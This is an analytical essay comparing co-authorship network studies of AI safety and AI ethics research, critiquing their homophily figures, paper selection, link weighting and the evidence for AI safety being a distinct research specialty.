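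Forum posts are awkward to add to a citation map. They usually refer to each other by hyperlinks, so the analyst has to extract the links and decide whether a passing mention counts as a citation. Without those links, the analyst can place a post only by co-citation, and only if indexed papers cite it. Posts also range from a paragraph to the length of a book, and some later become papers, so a simple count would give very different works equal weight and include some work twice.

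An analyst could include only the posts that indexed papers cite. That would find many of the influential posts, but often years late, and it would miss the ordinary exchanges in which researchers answer and correct each other.

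## AI safety research mapped by co-authorship

Two studies have mapped co-authorship in AI safety research, and their results seem to conflict. One found safety researchers sharply divided from AI ethics researchers, and the other found nearly everyone in AI safety connected. Both results depend heavily on how each study selected papers and labelled authors.

### Safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller argue that safety and ethics researchers form two largely separate communities. They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, three on ethics or safety and nine on machine learning or language processing. They kept the 11,831 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords.

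In a test on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91 per cent of safety papers and 80 per cent of ethics papers. They also had false-positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent, so Roytburg and Miller used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts. This removed nearly half the papers, leaving 6,442 by 20,690 authors. On a sample of 120 decisions, the model's decisions matched one human annotator's in 91 per cent of cases and the other's in 94 per cent.

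Roytburg and Miller also used keywords to classify papers. A paper was pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and otherwise mixed. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They classified authors in the same way, by combining the scores of each author's papers. Some of the distinctions between the lists are odd. "Jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules, is a safety term and "hate speech" is an ethics term, so a paper on jailbreaking a chatbot to make it produce hate speech counts as mixed.

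Roytburg and Miller built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Homophily, the share of links that join authors of the same kind, was 83.1 per cent overall. It was 73.5 per cent for safety authors alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors alone. They conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people who both work exclusively on safety or both work exclusively on ethics.

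That cannot be right. Only 1,233 authors in the network were pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics, while 2,328, or 51 per cent, were mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot be linked in the network, because any paper they wrote together would have no keywords from either list and so would not be in the collection. A network of only pure authors would therefore have 100 per cent homophily.

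The percentages themselves suggest what happened to the mixed authors. It looks like a mistake that the overall figure is higher than the figures for both groups, but this is what happens when there are only two groups. Suppose there are 1,000 links, of which 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 cross between the sides:

| | Calculation | Homophily |
|---|---|---|
| All links | (469 + 362) / 1,000 | 83.1% |
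| Links of safety authors | 469 / (469 + 169) | 73.5% |
| Links of ethics authors | 362 / (362 + 169) | 68.2% |

All 169 cross links count against each group, but they count only once in the total. The same arithmetic reproduces all ten sets of homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller report, to within 0.1 percentage points, so there can be no links to a third group. They apparently assigned each mixed author to one side, perhaps the one that matched more of the author's keywords, but they do not describe this step. An unknown share of the 83.1 per cent is therefore links between people who have worked on both subjects. The code and data are public, so someone could calculate this share.

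With these numbers of links, random mixing would put about 51 per cent of them within a side. The observed 83.1 per cent is still high, and only about a third as many links cross between the sides as random mixing would produce. But part of the excess arises because a shared paper's keywords count towards both co-authors' labels. Suppose everyone writes three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and is labelled by the topic of most of their papers. If two people share one safety paper, each has a 3 in 4 chance of being labelled a safety author. The probability that they are on the same side is then (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5 per cent, although neither prefers co-authors from their own side.

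Shuffling the labels among authors, as Roytburg and Miller did, does not correct for this, because it breaks the link between the labels and the papers. A better method would label each co-author using only the papers that the pair did not write together.

Roytburg and Miller's second network partly avoids the problem. Its nodes are papers, and a link joins two papers that share an author, so a paper's label comes from its own words. Homophily was 71.2 per cent, against about 52 per cent expected by chance. That is a score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (complete separation), compared with 0.66 for the author network. Only 46.5 per cent of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers, and the rest led to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a few people who write on both subjects. Prolific authors have a large effect in such a network, since someone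 with 20 papers adds 190 links.

The number of mixed authors, those who have used both vocabularies, also suggests a moderate division. If each author's papers were drawn at random from the collection, 59 per cent of authors with two papers would be mixed, and 81 per cent of those with three. The actual figure for all authors with two or more papers was 51 per cent, so authors stay on one side more often than they would by chance.

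### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the same people were on 52.9 per cent of the paths. So a few authors lie on most of the shortest paths between any two groups in this network, and the division between safety and ethics adds only about 5 percentage points. For the best-connected 5 per cent, the figures were 88.1 per cent with the real labels and 86.4 per cent with the shuffled ones.

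Their reason for calling these connections extremely fragile is weak. The top 1 per cent carried no paths after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but those 100 would have included the top 1 per cent, who could not carry paths once removed. The share also fell to zero with shuffled labels. The change in homophily is better evidence. It rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent when they removed 400 authors, about 9 per cent of the network, so well-connected authors do account for many of the cross links. This is expected if people who write more papers also write on more subjects.

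The distances between authors do not show two closed communities either. The table gives the share of author pairs that are within a given number of co-authorship links of each other.

| Maximum number of links | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five links, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. Average path length differs little between the groups. The main difference is that the safety side is fairly well connected, while the ethics side is more scattered.

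Roytburg and Miller put more weight on a comparison with chance. When they shuffled the labels, the safety–ethics figure at five links rose from 16.9 to 21.5 per cent. Shuffling should bring that figure to the average for all pairs, but if the two sides are of similar size, the average of the three figures at five links is only 18 or 19 per cent. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the shuffle included the mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more co-authors. In that case, pure authors are harder to reach partly because they have published less, whichever side they are on.

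Researchers show a real preference for co-authors in their own field, though the 83.1 per cent figure probably overstates it. The data do not support the claim that the two fields depend on a handful of brokers, because most of the concentration remains when the labels are assigned at random.

### Two hundred papers chosen by hand

*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 study by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, examined research within AI safety using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. The students picked the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They started with landmark papers, added others through social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers, then checked the selection against four expert reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus. Agreement on a canon would be a sign of a specialty, so it would be useful to know how much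 the four lists overlap.

The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. A single component contained more than 95 per cent of the authors and 95.6 per cent of the institutions. Within it, university and company authors formed separate clusters. Fewer than 10 per cent of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness centrality. Most had moved in mid-career, often between universities and industry.

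The giant component is weaker evidence of a community than it looks. Searching for more papers by prominent researchers favours papers that share authors, so the selection itself creates connections. The author lists are also long, with 9.1 different authors for every paper, compared with 3.2 in the conference collection. If two papers have 100 authors each and one person in common, they form a component of 199 people, most of whom may never have heard of the other team. Newman's biomedical network was almost as connected, though it was far too large to be one specialty.

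To limit the influence of long author lists, the students weighted links by a formula they attribute to Newman. But Newman divides by $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of authors, while they divided by its square root, which is a much weaker correction.

| Authors on the paper | Links | Total weight with $1/(n-1)$ | Total weight with $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 5 | 15 |
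| 100 | 4,950 | 50 | 497 |

With the students' formula, one paper with 100 authors has as much weight as 497 papers with two authors. Large company teams therefore still form heavy clusters, which may partly explain why company and university authors look so separate on the map. Neither formula changes the size of the giant component.

The finding about people with several affiliations also needs a fairer comparison. Someone with only one paper in the collection has a betweenness of zero, because that paper's authors are all directly linked to each other, and has had no chance to show a different affiliation on another paper. Most of the 1,815 authors are probably in this position. If fewer than 10 per cent of all authors make up over 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile, at most about 300 people are above it, although a quarter of all authors would be about 450. That is possible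 if most authors are tied at zero. The students should therefore compare people who moved with people who stayed and wrote the same number of papers. Moving between institutions may well create connections, but these figures cannot separate that effect from the effect of writing more papers.

### A trading zone

The students conclude that AI safety is more a trading zone than a unified field. Universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent. The historian of science Peter Galison popularized the term by applying it to physics, where theorists, experimenters and instrument makers cooperate without sharing one outlook.

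In the map of institutions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers, but elite universities ranked above them in eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong links to other well-connected institutions. Assortativity in this network was 0.087. By assortativity, the students seem to mean the tendency of institutions to link with others of the same type, on the same scale from random mixing to complete separation as the 0.66 and 0.40 above.

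A value of 0.087 means that links depend very little on the type of institution, as one would expect in a unified field. The students' argument for a trading zone, however, relies on dense clusters of the same type with ties between them. The two findings can both hold because they come from different networks. A paper by fifty Anthropic researchers forms a tight cluster in the network of people but adds no link to the network of institutions. Leaving out collaboration within each institution makes the field look less divided by sector than it is.

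Co-authorship also doesn't show whether the institutions exchange money, computing power or legitimacy, as they are supposed to, or whether those institutions have different outlooks. Someone who trains at Berkeley, joins a company and keeps writing with former colleagues may simply be moving within one job market. To show a trading zone, the students would need evidence that university and company researchers hold different standards or goals and cooperate anyway.

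Readers mainly objected to the choice of papers. One pointed out that one mentoring programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as in the whole collection. The same reader suspected that universities look central partly because such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. Another noted that about 5,000 papers cite just one paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and asked the students to state whose idea of the canon they had used.

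Thieser, one of the students, replied that every hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of whoever picked it, which was why they had asked for comments. They had considered using citations but chose co-authorship because it is easier to interpret, and had avoided keywords because they feared distorting a scattered, interdisciplinary field. They agreed that a larger collection would be an important check. They added that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation, which would also make universities look more central, and said they would look into how common this was.

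The students also hoped to add a comparison field, possibly AI capabilities or blockchain research. This may be the most useful addition, because without one nobody can tell whether people who change institutions are more central in AI safety than in other fields. They promised a follow-up with revised maps, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

### Why the two maps differ

| | *Mind the Gap!* | *What holds AI safety together?* |
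|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6,442 from twelve conference venues | 200 that the students consider the canon |
| Authors in the network | 4,564 with at least two papers | 1,815, including those with one paper |
| Different authors per paper in the collection | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Groups compared | Safety and ethics | Universities, companies and non-profits |
| Main result | 83.1% of links within a side | Over 95% of authors in one component |

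The two results are compatible. A network can be a single component even if 83.1 per cent of its links fall within one side or the other, because a few links between the sides are enough to connect everyone. AI safety researchers could also co-author mostly with each other, whatever kind of institution they work for, and seldom with ethics researchers. The Columbia students could not have found a division between safety and ethics, since a canon of AI safety presumably contains little ethics research. Roytburg and Miller did not examine whether universities and companies work together.

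AI safety itself also looks more connected in one study than in the other. Some chain of co-authors connects at least nine in ten pairs of authors in the hand-picked collection, while chains of up to seven links connect only 40 per cent of safety pairs in the conference collection. Longer chains would connect more, but the contrast suggests that a small canon makes a field look closer than a broad collection does. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which removes many company papers with long author lists. Their safety keywords also include "explainability" and "out-of-distribution", so their safety group includes people who may have no contact with the authors in the canon.

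Applying both methods to both collections would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of papers. The Columbia students could label their authors by subject, and Roytburg and Miller could label theirs by type of institution.

### Evidence about the people

Co-authorship cannot show whether AI safety researchers regard a wider group as their colleagues. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton looked for such a group by examining how people build and spread knowledge in four settings: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and the study of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing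 knowledge.

A talk announcement from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy mentions a second project, on the day-to-day work of people in AI alignment. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the team had asked people what working on alignment means. Many in the community had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, philosophy or physics. They had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They also built on each other's forum posts very quickly, without waiting for peer review.

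This is closer to the definition of a specialty than anything in the co-authorship data, because it covers both shared problems and mutual recognition. But the team began with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, and people with the same funder are likely to have similar views. Ahmed also openly criticizes the community and its influence, which may make it look more like a bloc than its members would say it is. The community she describes includes donors, forecasters and career advisers, so a research specialty would be only part of it. Many researchers in the broader paper collections, such as those who work on adversarial examples, may not belong to it.

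Established members of a specialty choose and train newcomers, which helps distinguish it from a shared topic. AI safety has training programmes that do this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to one of them, MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew roughly twentyfold in three years. Most applicants are not admitted, and those who are may not publish, so neither applications nor admissions measure how many researchers the field has gained. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of this training and for many of the non-profits that do the research. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

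Membership in the Alignment Forum is even more direct evidence of recognition. Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Few fields keep such an explicit record of whom their members accept. Transformer also cites the AI professor David Krueger, who asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. A common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Such researchers could be central to the specialty but absent from the conference papers Roytburg and Miller analyzed.

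The same closeness can cut a group off from others working on the same problem. Some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. Social network analysts made a similar complaint about physicists who studied small worlds. If the language-processing researchers are right, people who study the insides of language models belong to at least two communities, although a keyword search would put them in one.

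Companies may look isolated in co-authorship networks partly because some of their research is never published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people took on. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts organisations and their staff instead of papers, so it includes people who publish nothing, but it doesn't show whether staff at different organisations know each other.

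### Shared views and shared standards

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, found the field more split than outsiders might assume. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the disagreements were among people who already shared a central concern. The sample was informal and the summary is one person's interpretation. The findings still usefully qualify Ahmed's picture of one coherent community, though colleagues can work closely and disagree about strategy.

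People also disagree about who is in the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and argue that this view conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. On the simple view, work on biased hiring software would count as AI safety, and the divide that Roytburg and Miller measured would fall within the field rather than at its boundary. A co-authorship network cannot settle the dispute, because the analyst has to take a side before labelling the authors.

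A specialty's members should also broadly agree on what counts as good evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes to check this by coding alignment papers for five markers. The full study will cover at least 30 papers from four areas: training on human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and robustness. Two people will code each paper. So far, Navaie has coded ten papers without a second coder.

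| Marker | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets the standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reports its results completely | 1 |

Navaie concludes from ten papers that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research, but the sample is too small to show this. If a quarter of all alignment papers had been independently verified, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6 per cent of the time. The marker is also hard for a new paper to meet, because other teams can seldom replicate a result before it is published. Searching later papers for replications would be a fairer test.

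Nine out of ten papers discussed their limitations. This could be a shared norm, but Navaie set a low bar for this marker, and authors in many fields include a limitations section. The plan has no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, so it cannot show whether alignment researchers have standards of their own. If it stops at 30 papers, it will also have only seven or eight per area, too few to tell whether the four areas share standards.
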